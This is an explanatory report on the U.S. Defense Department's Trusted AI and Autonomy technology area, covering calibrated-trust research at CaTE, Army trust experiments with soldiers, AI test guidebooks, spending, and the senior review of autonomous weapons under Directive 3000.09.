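# The Pentagon's Trusted AI and Autonomy Critical Technology Area

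## What was the Trusted AI and Autonomy critical technology area?

Trusted AI and Autonomy was one of 14 "critical technology areas" that the United States Department of Defense named in February 2022 as priorities for military research and development. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, or OUSD(R&E), issued the list. The area covered artificial intelligence, machine learning and the autonomy of robots and unmanned vehicles. Its stated focus was AI assurance, which means producing evidence that an AI system will work as intended, safely and securely, in the conditions where people will use it. In November 2025, the office cut the list to six areas and replaced Trusted AI and Autonomy with "Applied Artificial Intelligence."

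MeriTalk noted in *Pentagon to Form New Innovation Board* that the Trump administration has rebranded the department as the Department of War. The department's legal name has not changed.

### The office and its principal directors

The under secretary who heads the research and engineering office is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Maynard Holliday, then acting assistant secretary for critical technologies, outlined the office's structure in a May 2024 talk, *Critical Technologies* (2024). The under secretary oversees three assistant secretaries, the Missile Defense Agency, and DARPA, which funds high-risk military research. Holliday's own branch held ten of the 14 critical technology areas, including Trusted AI and Autonomy.

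Each of those ten had a principal director, whose main product was a roadmap. According to the Department of Defense's web page *Critical Technologies*, the roadmaps were meant to set the department's technical direction and get industry, universities and foreign partners to support it. The directors also had to track the state of the art, copying the commercial sector quickly where that made sense and taking the lead where it didn't.

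The post is a coordinator's job, since its official descriptions mention leading, unifying and coordinating but no power to move another organization's money. The list of areas also left the military services room to choose what to fund. According to the Department of Defense's *Critical Technology Areas*, a guide for its small-business research program, each military component writes research topics for its own needs, and the topics "generally align" with the areas. A service could also fund something else, and the guide has a second table of technologies for that purpose. When Holliday presented the AI area's successes in 2024, all five examples were projects of other bodies, such as the Air Force's research laboratory, DARPA and the Office of Naval Research.

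### Trust as an obstacle to autonomy

The word "trusted" had appeared earlier in two reports by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advised the secretary of defense.

The first was the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force found that the military was neglecting autonomous functions that already worked, such as automated take-off and landing, path planning, and automatic return to base when a drone loses its radio link. Designs were poor, the services did not coordinate their research, and commanders had rushed unmanned systems to Iraq and Afghanistan without time for training, so troops often first learned to use them in combat. The task force wrote that, as a result, commanders and operators did not trust the autonomous functions to work as intended in every situation.

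The distrust had some basis. The task force reported that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing (testing with real users in realistic conditions) before it went to the field. It also described many current designs as brittle, meaning they worked in the situations their engineers expected but failed in others.

The task force recommended giving up the popular scales of "levels of autonomy". Such a scale implies that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, but a computer may handle navigation while a person makes every decision about the sensors, and that split may change an hour later. The task force said designers should instead state which mental tasks go to the machine and which to the human, for each phase of a mission and each rank of user. It also asked for a research program on new test methods, including methods for "measuring the user's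 trust in the system". Testers were used to checking every requirement by running every path through the software, and that method fails when software responds to a changing environment in ways nobody can list in advance. The Pentagon launched a center for that purpose, CaTE, in 2023.

Four years later, trust had become the central issue rather than one obstacle among several. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) called it "core to DoD's success in broader adoption of autonomy" and divided the problem into two parts. First, a system has to be designed to be trustworthy in the missions it was built for. Second, once it is in use, people or other machines have to be able to tell whether it is still working within its competence, and step in if it is not.

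The study listed what gets in the way:

- A machine may sense and reason quite differently from its human teammates, and so work from different assumptions about the same scene.
- It may not notice that it has left the conditions it was designed for, or that someone is feeding it false GPS signals.
- Its operators may be unable to see what it is doing, predict it, correct it, or reconstruct its reasoning afterwards.
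- Human and machine may be pursuing different goals. The board's example was a group of airliner accidents in the 1990s, in which the crew was trying to stay on the landing path while the flight computer was trying to abort the landing.
- Clumsy interfaces slow everything down when time is short.
- A system that keeps learning will outgrow its original verification and validation, the checks that it meets its specification and that the specification meets the real need.

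Commercial experience was of limited help with these problems, because a warehouse operator can arrange the building to suit the robots and nobody is trying to deceive the robots.

The board argued that users' trust should match what a system can do, which the field calls calibrated trust, because both over-trust and under-trust would lead to misuse. It recommended that an independent group attack the design as an enemy would at every stage, a practice called "red teaming". It also said programs should budget for data, simulation and testing from the beginning. Developmental testing, done while engineers are still building a system, should merge with operational testing into one evaluation that continues for as long as the system is in service. Citing tight budgets, the board suggested ten demonstration projects rather than major new programs.

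The Federation of American Scientists, in *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*, objected that the board had not considered catastrophic failure modes in any depth. The board's study warns of "high-regret" outcomes, including the killing of friendly troops, but treats them mainly as problems that careful design and red teaming should prevent. This is probably because the Pentagon had asked the 2016 group what stood in the way of "greater operational use", just as it had asked the 2012 task force how to use autonomy "more aggressively". Both reports treat trust primarily as a condition for fielding more autonomy, and safety as part of earning that trust.

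Both reports went to the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics. Congress has since split that post in two, and one of the new posts covers research and engineering. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the board to merge with the Defense Innovation Board, a younger panel known for its technology executives, as the Department of War announced in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). The two old boards were to close once the new one existed, according to the Department of Defense's notice *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). Under its *Charter* (2026), filed on February 25, the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board reports to the secretary or deputy secretary through the under secretary for research and engineering, who can also assign its studies. Defense One asked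 the Pentagon whether the new board would meet in public, as the Defense Innovation Board had, but got no answer, according to *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). The board's three-day meeting in May 2026 was closed, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

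### The memo of February 1, 2022

For most of this period the Pentagon handled AI and autonomy separately. Autonomy had its own research community and roadmap, which Jon Bornstein presented in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015), taking the 2012 report as the starting point. AI later had its own principal director, Jill Crisman, who came from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's main AI office. According to the Department of Defense's biography *Dr. Jill Crisman*, her job was to write a department-wide AI roadmap and coordinate plans and investments, and neither her title nor the job description included autonomy.

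Heidi Shyu, under secretary for research and engineering in the Biden administration, combined trusted AI and autonomy into one area. She explained why in an interview that December, which Jane Edwards reported in *Heidi Shyu Highlights DOD's Need for Trusted AI, Machine Learning* (2022). Shyu said industry was spending billions of dollars each on machine learning and autonomy, and she wanted to "make sure we converge on trusted AI ML, trusted autonomy". Her goal was affordable unmanned vehicles that could survive in combat, which required both.

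The merger dates from Shyu's six-page memo of February 1, 2022, *USD(R&E) Technology Vision for an Era of Competition*. In it, she sorted 14 technologies into three groups.

| Group | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Seed areas of emerging opportunity | Biotechnology; quantum science; future wireless networks (FutureG); advanced materials |
| Effective adoption areas | Trusted AI and autonomy; integrated network systems-of-systems; microelectronics; space technology; renewable energy generation and storage; advanced computing and software; human-machine interfaces |
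| Defense-specific areas | Directed energy; hypersonics; integrated sensing and cyber |

The middle group was for fields with "existing vibrant commercial sector activity". For these, the memo's general policy was to adopt the best commercial products quickly and save the department's own development money for things that only the military needs. This may help explain the emphasis on assurance, although Shyu did not spell out this reasoning. If companies build most of the AI, much of what remains for the Pentagon is finding out whether it works against an enemy, which the 2016 study said commercial systems rarely face. The grouping also, awkwardly, made human-machine interfaces a separate area with its own director, even though the 2016 study had counted them among the barriers to trust.

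The memo defined AI as the software engineering discipline of getting software to perform "tasks that currently require human intelligence". The word "currently" means that a task drops out of the definition once software does it routinely. The memo defined machine learning as the part of AI that trains software on examples, simulations or experience instead of programming it directly. It defined autonomy as the branch of engineering that enables robots to do more with less human involvement.

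That last definition covers only robots, whereas the Defense Science Board had also counted software with no body, such as a program that plans air operations, as "autonomy at rest". In another way the memo's definition is looser. The board had said that a machine following fixed rules is merely automated, and that an autonomous one must put together and choose among courses of action for itself. The memo doesn't require this, so a robot arm repeating one programmed movement would seem to qualify.

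Shyu did not define "trusted". The area's central promise was a single sentence saying that, as the technology matured, the department would focus on "evidence-based AI-assurance and enabling operational effectiveness". Shyu set no standard of evidence, budget or deadline for it. The small-business guide reproduced the sentence in full, but the summaries of the area on the Critical Technologies web page and in Holliday's 2024 slides left it out. Both summaries kept the line about trusted systems being "imperative to dominate future conflicts".

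The memo previewed a full strategy, which had to wait for the administration's overall defense strategy, as Defense One reported in *Pentagon Previews New Tech Strategy, Updates Priorities List*. The Department of Defense's *National Defense Science & Technology Strategy 2023* (2023) came out on May 9, 2023, almost five years after Congress had asked for one. It repeated the 14 areas and added a method for choosing among investments. The department would simulate whole military campaigns to see which technologies make a difference, then try out prototypes in joint experiments with the services. The strategy also committed the department to revising its priorities as evidence came in. Will Thomas, in *Technology Strategies Stake Out Policies to Bolster US Position* (2023), called the 12-page document a "broad outline", which overstates its detail on AI. The passage on the critical technology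 areas names trusted AI and autonomy without describing it, and does not rank the 14 areas or explain what would count as evidence of trust.

### Sablon's research priorities

Kimberly Sablon, the principal director for Trusted AI and Autonomy, detailed her program in a set of Department of Defense slides titled *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*. She is a physicist who had previously been director of science and technology at Army Futures Command.

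Sablon's slides are undated, and the file's 2025 upload date is a poor guide to when she spoke. She most likely gave the talk in 2023 or early 2024, though she may have been using an old template. The slides' header has the office of the "Deputy Technology Officer for Critical Technologies", while Holliday's slides of May 2024 already use the later name, Office of the Assistant Secretary. Sablon's slides also list CaTE, which opened in 2023, among the things the area "is standing up". The newer office name appears in her *Biography* from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), the university consortium that hosts the slides.

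Sablon assumed that in future wars, opponents would have nearly equal technology, communications would be intermittent, and decoys and false signals would be normal. Three lines of research followed from this assumption.

Robust AI was meant to keep working in new places and conditions, and to resist tampering with its inputs or training data. One slide shows the labels "rifle" and "SpeedLimit65", apparently from image classifiers that had misidentified doctored objects. Sablon proposed adversarial testing and red teaming from a system's development through its deployment, much as the Defense Science Board had urged in 2016.

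Human-centered AI, which she also called "warfighter trust", covered CaTE and the effort to build measures of calibrated trust into ordinary engineering work. Soldiers were to take part in experiments with prototypes and simulations, and engineers would use the results to derive requirements for trust and performance.

Scaling AI meant getting it to scattered units with bad connections. The usual approach gathers all the data in one place and processes it there, which fails when an enemy cuts the network. Sablon wanted models that run "at the edge", on the vehicle or with the unit, and keep learning through federated learning, in which many sites train a shared model without pooling their raw data. Higher-level software would then have to select which model to send where. Much of this was still an aspiration. The slide on autonomous systems runs from "Where are we across the Department?"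 to "Where do we want to be?", with networks of cooperating autonomous systems at the latter end.

The area put its plans into practice through a set of AI hubs, described in the slides as "capability incubators". Five pilot hubs covered camera and infrared imagery, sonar, signals intelligence, modeling and reasoning, and maneuver. Sablon planned to extend them to radar, lidar (laser ranging) and hyperspectral imaging, which records many more wavelengths than the eye can see. She also wanted common infrastructure so that laboratories could share data they had previously kept to themselves. Joint teams were to work on seeing through camouflage and deception, distributed decision-making, and adversarial testing. According to the summary slide, the area was supporting and expanding all of this "as funding allows". The slide gives no location or budget for any of the hubs.

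Sablon also addressed counter-autonomy, which means defeating an enemy's autonomous systems while protecting one's own. The 2012 task force had found little evidence that anyone at the Pentagon was planning for this. Sablon proposed finding the weaknesses peculiar to autonomous systems, first to fix them in American and allied systems and then to exploit them in the enemy's. She said resilience would deter adversaries and give American troops a reason to trust their own machines.

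Holliday's chart shows Sablon still in the post in May 2024, but she had reportedly left by March 2025. OrangeSlices AI's *DoD OUSD R&E Principal Director for Trusted AI and Autonomy exits* reports that the director left for a chief technology officer's job in industry. Its freely visible text doesn't name the director, but it mentions setting up the science and technology directorate at Army Futures Command, which matches Sablon's career. No announcement of a successor has come to light. The area stayed on the list for about eight more months, possibly with nobody in charge of it.

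## How did the office try to measure trust in AI, and what did it spend?

Sablon's work on "warfighter trust" depended on the idea of calibrated trust, which the Defense Science Board had taken up in 2016. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024) distinguish trust from trustworthiness in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*. Trust is the user's belief that a system will be helpful and safe in a given situation, while trustworthiness is the corresponding property of the system. Trust is calibrated when the two match, but they can stop matching because both users' beliefs and systems change.

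Overtrust means relying on a system more than its performance justifies, and undertrust means relying on it less. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering*, Meno and Saliba (2025) linked over-reliance to misplaced confidence and poor oversight, and under-use to less effective missions. Their project concerned AI in armaments.

Suppose a drone's software identifies vehicles correctly 90% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in dust, while the operator, working alone, is right 75% of the time in both. Half the missions are in clear air and half in dust, and each time the operator must choose between the software's answer and their own.

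| How the operator uses the software | Clear air | Dust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on it | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never relies on it | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Relies on it only in clear air | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Relies on it only in dust | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

Calibration adds 7.5 percentage points here without any improvement to the software, but the operator has to be able to tell when the air is dusty. If they misjudge it one time in five, the average falls to 79.5%, and if they guess, it falls to 75%. Calibration also helps less when dusty air is rare. If 95% of missions took place in clear air, an operator who always relied on the software would be right 88.5% of the time, and a calibrated one would do less than a percentage point better.

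The example also shows a problem with asking people for one overall trust rating. An operator who expects the software to be right 75% of the time in all conditions is correct about its average accuracy, but would have no reason to use it in clear air and ignore it in dust.

### The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation

The research and engineering office launched CaTE in 2023 with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center. At the time, no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI, according to the university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. CaTE was supposed to develop those standards, as well as methods for producing evidence for assurance. The university said CaTE would work with all the military branches and was the first such hub under a nongovernmental organization.

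In an August 2023 interview for DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*, Sablon said she wanted researchers, testers and acquisition staff to agree on what counts as evidence, so that companies selling to the Pentagon would know which standards to meet. CaTE would first collect qualitative data from tabletop exercises, in which troops talk through a battle around a map, then use the data to design simulations. Sablon also wanted degree programs or professional certificates in testing AI, and her slides list an academic center for testing autonomous systems. She hoped the CDAO, the office that deploys AI across the Pentagon, would take the standards further, since its mission also included testing.

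The interview took place one day after Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. At the time, the Pentagon had no standard way to measure whether troops trusted such systems appropriately. CaTE's guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons came out about four months before Replicator's deadline.

Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice wrote the CaTE guidebook, which the Software Engineering Institute published on April 11, 2025, according to the research summary *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). The guidebook is for people who develop and test weapons that use machine learning, and it covers both the trustworthiness of the system and the operator's trust in it. It also covers ethics and draws on "emerging practices, frameworks, metrics, measures, formats, and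 tools", according to a second summary, *CaTE Guidebook provides recommendations on discussing, designing, and integrating trust* (2026). Companion guides cover how to design human-machine teams and how to test the way people work with AI. The guides are advisory, so a weapons program still has to decide which recommendations to follow and how much evidence is enough.

CaTE defines calibrated trust as an adjustment by people, who should come to place "an appropriate amount of trust" in a machine, given its strengths and weaknesses. The definition doesn't specify how much trust a particular error rate deserves, and nobody can apply it without first measuring what the machine does well and badly.

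CaTE also published advice on the data that engineers use to build AI systems. *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025) sets out a sequence of steps for development teams, with alternatives at some points. It describes the steps' strengths, weaknesses, preconditions and expected outcomes, and points to open-source software that can do the work. The report synthesizes academic literature and gives teams a useful choice of reasonable practices, but it does not test experimentally whether those practices produce more trustworthy weapons.

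### The Army's experiments with soldiers

A behavioral research laboratory at the Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey did the experimental work. CaTE asked it to develop measures of soldiers' trust in AI-enabled weapons, mainly armed drones and armed four-legged robots. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with a total of 114 soldiers, most of them infantry.

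| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned two kinds of attack, first without robots and then with the robots the Army might have in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched live drops from four kinds of drone, handled the equipment and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot in simulation |
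| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Trained on new systems and used them in mock battles over three weeks |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or fired a robot's gun (6 soldiers) |

The researchers took the simulation's terrain and scenarios from the tabletop exercise, and added mistakes that operators and machines had made in the earlier events. At the force-on-force exercises, members of one platoon filled in trust questionnaires before training, after training, after the platoon missions and after the company missions. Repeating the questions lets researchers see whether trust changes with experience.

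The live-fire event came closest to a direct test of calibration. The researchers divided the 18 drone users into three groups, and the drone's success differed between groups. If trust is calibrated, the soldiers with the worst-performing drone should trust it least. The event stopped when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, so only four of its six users adjusted the sights and finished a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the drone failures an important data point on trust, but they don't report how the groups' trust scores compared.

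The laboratory developed its own questionnaire because existing surveys had mostly used civilians, or young military personnel with little field experience, and did not cover combat. Two experienced soldiers at West Point, the Army's academy, helped the team write questions comparing an AI system with a human "battle buddy". The questions covered, for example, whether a soldier would count on the machine to stay concealed, provide covering fire, avoid hitting friendly troops, or carry out an order to kill without being micromanaged.

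The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If a questionnaire measures trust well, these groups should correspond to recognizable parts of trust. Three of the four groups made some sense. They covered whether the device works and follows the plan, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth was odd because questions that expressed trust counted negatively in it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust", and suggested that confusing questions, including some that asked two things at once, might be part of the reason. The analysis used data from 67 soldiers across three events, a small sample for this method, so the groupings might change with more data.

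The laboratory also has a large collection of recordings from a month that researchers spent with soldiers before, during and after the force-on-force exercises. They put audio recorders on commanders and body cameras on operators, and followed units with their own cameras. Researchers had not yet analyzed most of this material when the paper appeared. So far, the Army work has produced a method and a useful negative result about one questionnaire, but little evidence on whether soldiers' trust changes with a weapon's performance.

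### Can a questionnaire measure calibrated trust?

One advantage of general-purpose surveys is that researchers have already tested them. Mezzacappa and colleagues cite several, including the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a short questionnaire validated for automated systems. Surveys are cheap, and researchers can give them to soldiers in the field. They can also reveal doubts that don't show in behavior, such as when a soldier dislikes a robot but uses it under orders.

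Researchers can instead watch what people do. In the virtual environment, the Army team measured how much soldiers relied on the equipment as well as what they said about it. In the invented drone example, an observer would count how often the operator accepts the software's answer in clear air and in dust. A calibrated operator would show a large difference between the two. An operator who rated their trust "4 out of 5" might show that difference or none.

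Reliance is also an imperfect measure, because soldiers may accept an answer they doubt when they have no time to check it, or check one they believe when they have nothing else to do. The researchers also need to know whether the machine was right each time, which is easy in a simulation but much harder in a mock battle at night. It would make sense to use both measures and pay particular attention to cases where their results differ.

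Neither measure shows whether a system deserves trust. An appealing interface could raise trust scores without making the weapon more accurate, and soldiers could be perfectly calibrated about a useless weapon, in which case they would not use it. I think this objection is right about trust scores on their own, but calibration was never meant to be judged from the score alone.

 It takes a separate measurement of the system, in the same conditions, to compare the score with.

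In *Developing AI Trust* (2024), written for military testers, Razin and Alexander considered discussions of trustworthiness too focused on technology and instead examined how people come to trust a system. The research and engineering office had reason to consider both trustworthiness and trust, since its assistant director for autonomy had sponsored Tate's *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021) the year before the critical technology area existed.

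### Testing as a continuous process

Testers are responsible for measuring the system, and the research and engineering office has its own branch for developmental testing. In 2025 the branch issued two Department of Defense guidebooks, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September. The September guidebook covers machines that act physically, such as drones and robot submarines, and excludes software that only advises a human.

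The branch distinguishes between testing an AI component and testing the machine that contains it. Engineers can measure an image classifier's accuracy without having a particular use in mind. But an autonomous drone with an accurate classifier may still fail at its mission, so they have to test the whole system, including its sensors, its airframe and the people working with it.

This is difficult partly because requirements for autonomous behavior are often vague, contradictory or impossible to test. Machine-learning components can also be "black boxes", so success in tested scenarios is weak evidence of how they will perform in untested ones. Responsibility for safety moves from the user to designers, developers and testers, because no operator is continuously in control. The branch wrote that the department's models and measures for human-autonomy teams were "not yet comprehensive or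 mature", two years after CaTE started work on them.

The guidebook's answer is to gather evidence in many small steps:

- Testers break the mission and the system into parts, test the parts repeatedly, and combine the results.
- Simulation lets them explore far more conditions than they could afford to try in the field. Live tests then help show whether the simulation is believable. Department policy requires accreditation of each simulation for a specific use.
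- An assurance case sets out the argument that the system is safe or effective, linking each claim to its evidence. A claim that a drone will stay inside its assigned area might rest on simulations, flight tests and an automatic landing function.
- Adversarial testers try to make the system fail, and runtime assurance keeps its behavior within safe limits during operation.
- Testers can certify a system for one task at a time, and they continue testing after the military has accepted it.

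Traditionally, laboratory research, the contractor's tests, developmental testing and operational testing happen one after another. The guidebook recommends overlapping them, much as the Defense Science Board had in 2016. Testers also need to be involved from the start, because engineers have to build in the means of testing an autonomous system when they design it. Department policy already called for early involvement, but the branch acknowledged that it had often been minimal.

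In their September briefing *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) proposed a way to put this into practice. Both work for MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that supports the testing branch. Their "trustworthiness metric" is a set of checklists that the lead tester completes with the program manager and technical experts. Teams can repeat the exercise during development but should finish the last round before they write the test strategy.

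One checklist has 14 items about requirements, including whether end users helped write them, whether the system will log its activity, and whether there is a procedure for deciding when to retrain the model. The answers determine what to test. Testers should test up to the hardware's limits if the developers have defined them, and until the hardware fails if they haven't. If there is no documented way to replace the AI model, testers should ask for a demonstration of retraining and redeployment during live tests.

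This is a sensible planning tool, but it measures how carefully a team has worked rather than how well the system performs. A team could satisfy every item and still build a classifier that fails in dusty conditions. The briefing gives no formula or weights for turning the answers into a score, and Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to validate their recommendations in pilot projects.

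The briefing's definition of trustworthiness is also a poor fit for weapons. It comes from a National Institute of Standards and Technology glossary and covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, along with privacy. A targeting system could protect its data perfectly and still misidentify a truck. The briefing also cites the institute's broader framework for trustworthy AI, but the two are not interchangeable, and a program manager could reasonably wonder which one the metric refers to.

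### What the office spent

DefenseScoop reported in August 2023 that CaTE would get about $20 million. Sablon said this would fund the pilot through fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024, and that she was "hoping" to sustain it in the 2025 budget. The figure was planned before the launch, so actual spending may have been different. DefenseScoop did not say how the money would be divided among the Software Engineering Institute, the Army laboratory and other partners. It also did not name the program element, the numbered budget line that would link the money to a request and an appropriation by Congress.

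The institute's own contract is much larger, at $1.5 billion over five years, or an average of $300 million a year, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence*. The contract pays for the whole institute, including its work on cybersecurity and ordinary software, so it can't serve as a measure of spending on trust in AI. Even if all of CaTE's $20 million had gone to the institute in a single year, it would have equaled about 7% of the contract's annual average.

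Total spending on AI assurance would be harder to establish than spending on CaTE. The military services and other Pentagon components test their own systems, so the cost of checking a drone's software may be included in the drone's development budget without a separate label. The Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges and invests in test technology, pays some of the shared costs. Pomales and Charnetzki hoped that this center or the CDAO would supply tools to automate their checklists. Counting only projects with "trust" or "assurance" in their names would miss much of the relevant work, while counting every AI test program would include a lot of ordinary engineering.

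It is unclear whether CaTE still has funding in 2026. Its latest known publication is an August 2025 report on data curation. Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote that "future funding" would support the full analysis of their soldier data, but did not say that anyone had approved it. The Pentagon has renewed Carnegie Mellon's contract to run the Software Engineering Institute, which hosts CaTE, for another five years, the university announced in *Renewed Mission*. The renewal doesn't guarantee money for CaTE, which began as a pilot under a critical technology area that no longer exists.

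## What powers does the office have over autonomous weapons and other Pentagon AI bodies?

CaTE's guides are advisory, but the under secretary for research and engineering has binding authority over some weapons under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect that January.

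Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense. It requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. A department official gave a stricter account in June 2026, claiming that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop," according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator."

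### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three top officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

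All three have to agree, so the research and engineering office can stop a weapon from entering development. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need if one of the officials asks.

The office votes at a stage when there is no finished weapon to test. The approvers look at the design and at plans:

- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
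- Its targeting logic and the way troops will use it must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.
- The design must address the probability and consequences of failure, including tampering and cyberattack.
- Plans for testing must match the harm that an unintended attack could do.
- Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

Reviewers consider test results only in the review before fielding. By then, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The research and engineering office no longer has a vote at this stage, but it has a representative on the working group that supports both reviews. It also evaluates developmental testing, so it can supply much of the evidence that others use to decide.

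The research and engineering office also doesn't run the process. The military services and other sponsors submit their weapons to the under secretary for policy, who appoints the working group's chair. If a service wrongly concludes that its weapon is exempt, the request may never reach the office.

### Standards, thresholds and testers

Paragraph 2.3 of the directive gives the under secretary several continuing duties besides the vote. The under secretary oversees developmental testing, as well as the standards and metrics for that testing, safety certification and reliability. The under secretary must also maintain certification and training for the department's testers, which Sablon wanted too. The office must work with the director of operational testing and the services to provide for monitoring after a weapon's design or surroundings change, in case the changes require new tests.

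The under secretary also oversees research priorities for autonomy in weapons, including new test methods and "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability." The work on thresholds comes closest to addressing how much evidence is enough, a question Shyu's 2022 memo left open. The directive gives no figure. It calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and specifies that this doesn't mean removing all risk by never firing.

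If the office set a numerical threshold of at most one wrong engagement in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that a weapon met it. Firing 3,000 missiles would be impractical, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation, and the result would hold only for conditions like the simulated ones.

### What changed from the 2012 version

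The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already required two rounds of senior approval. The 2023 version kept both rounds but changed many details.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering, then for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
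| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised defense of crewed platforms and bases, with no selection of humans as targets | Supervised defense against materiel targets, now also covering deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints |
| Rules specific to AI | None | The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, and testing guidance from the CDAO |
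| Help for applicants | None specified | A working group and a flow chart |
| Urgent waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception |

A separate paragraph of the 2023 directive still requires the services to have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, which limits the effect of losing the exception for legal reviews.

The 2023 text also dropped a sentence from the 2012 text that required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not start choosing new targets if they lost contact with their operators. A weapon meant to choose its own targets after losing contact would now count as having an autonomous mode, and so would need senior review.

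The standard of proof is also lower than in 2012, when testing and training were supposed to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. Since 2023 they have only had to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. The lower standard is more realistic for machine learning, but it makes the lack of thresholds matter more.

### Two weapons under the directive

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose a soldier launches one whose software searches for a certain model of tank, chooses one and dives at it. The weapon would count as semi-autonomous only if the soldier had selected individual targets or a discrete group, such as one particular formation of tanks. Choosing the model isn't enough, because the directive specifically excludes a type of tank from counting as a group.

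None of the exemptions applies, because the munition is lethal and is used to attack rather than defend. The service therefore needs approval before formal development and again before fielding, even if the soldier can call off the attack.

If the same munition instead sends back video and waits for the soldier to pick a tank, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. A software update could turn this version into the autonomous one, but the update would require a review because the directive covers changes to existing weapons and weapons with both modes.

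A crewed warship may have a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. In automatic mode, the system detects the missiles, decides which to engage and fires, because a salvo may arrive faster than the crew can approve each shot. This is also an autonomous weapon, but it is exempt because the crew supervises it and can stop it, it targets objects, and it is defending the ship against an attack too fast or too large for people to handle.

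The exemption depends on how the crew uses the gun. If a commander wanted it to hunt for targets on shore by itself, that would no longer be local defense and would need specific approval. The exempt gun must still go through ordinary testing, acquisition and legal review. The 2012 text exempted only the defense of crewed platforms, so the same gun on an uncrewed ship would have needed senior review. Since 2023 it has been exempt there too, provided the ship is on operational deployment and an operator supervises the gun.

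### Has any weapon passed?

No weapon is publicly known to have passed the senior review. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was keeping quiet about its reviews nine months after the new directive took effect. The Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" about specific weapons in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

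This doesn't show that the review is a sham, because the services may have submitted few weapons or the approvals may be secret. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct, so they don't know whether the research and engineering office has ever rejected a weapon or how closely it examines test plans.

Defenders of the 2023 text argue that it at least made the review process usable. The old directive had confused people inside and outside the Pentagon. A former official whose office rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks that many insiders thought autonomous weapons were prohibited, while advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon had a secret stockpile of killer robots. According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department treated the review as a de facto barrier to developing such weapons.

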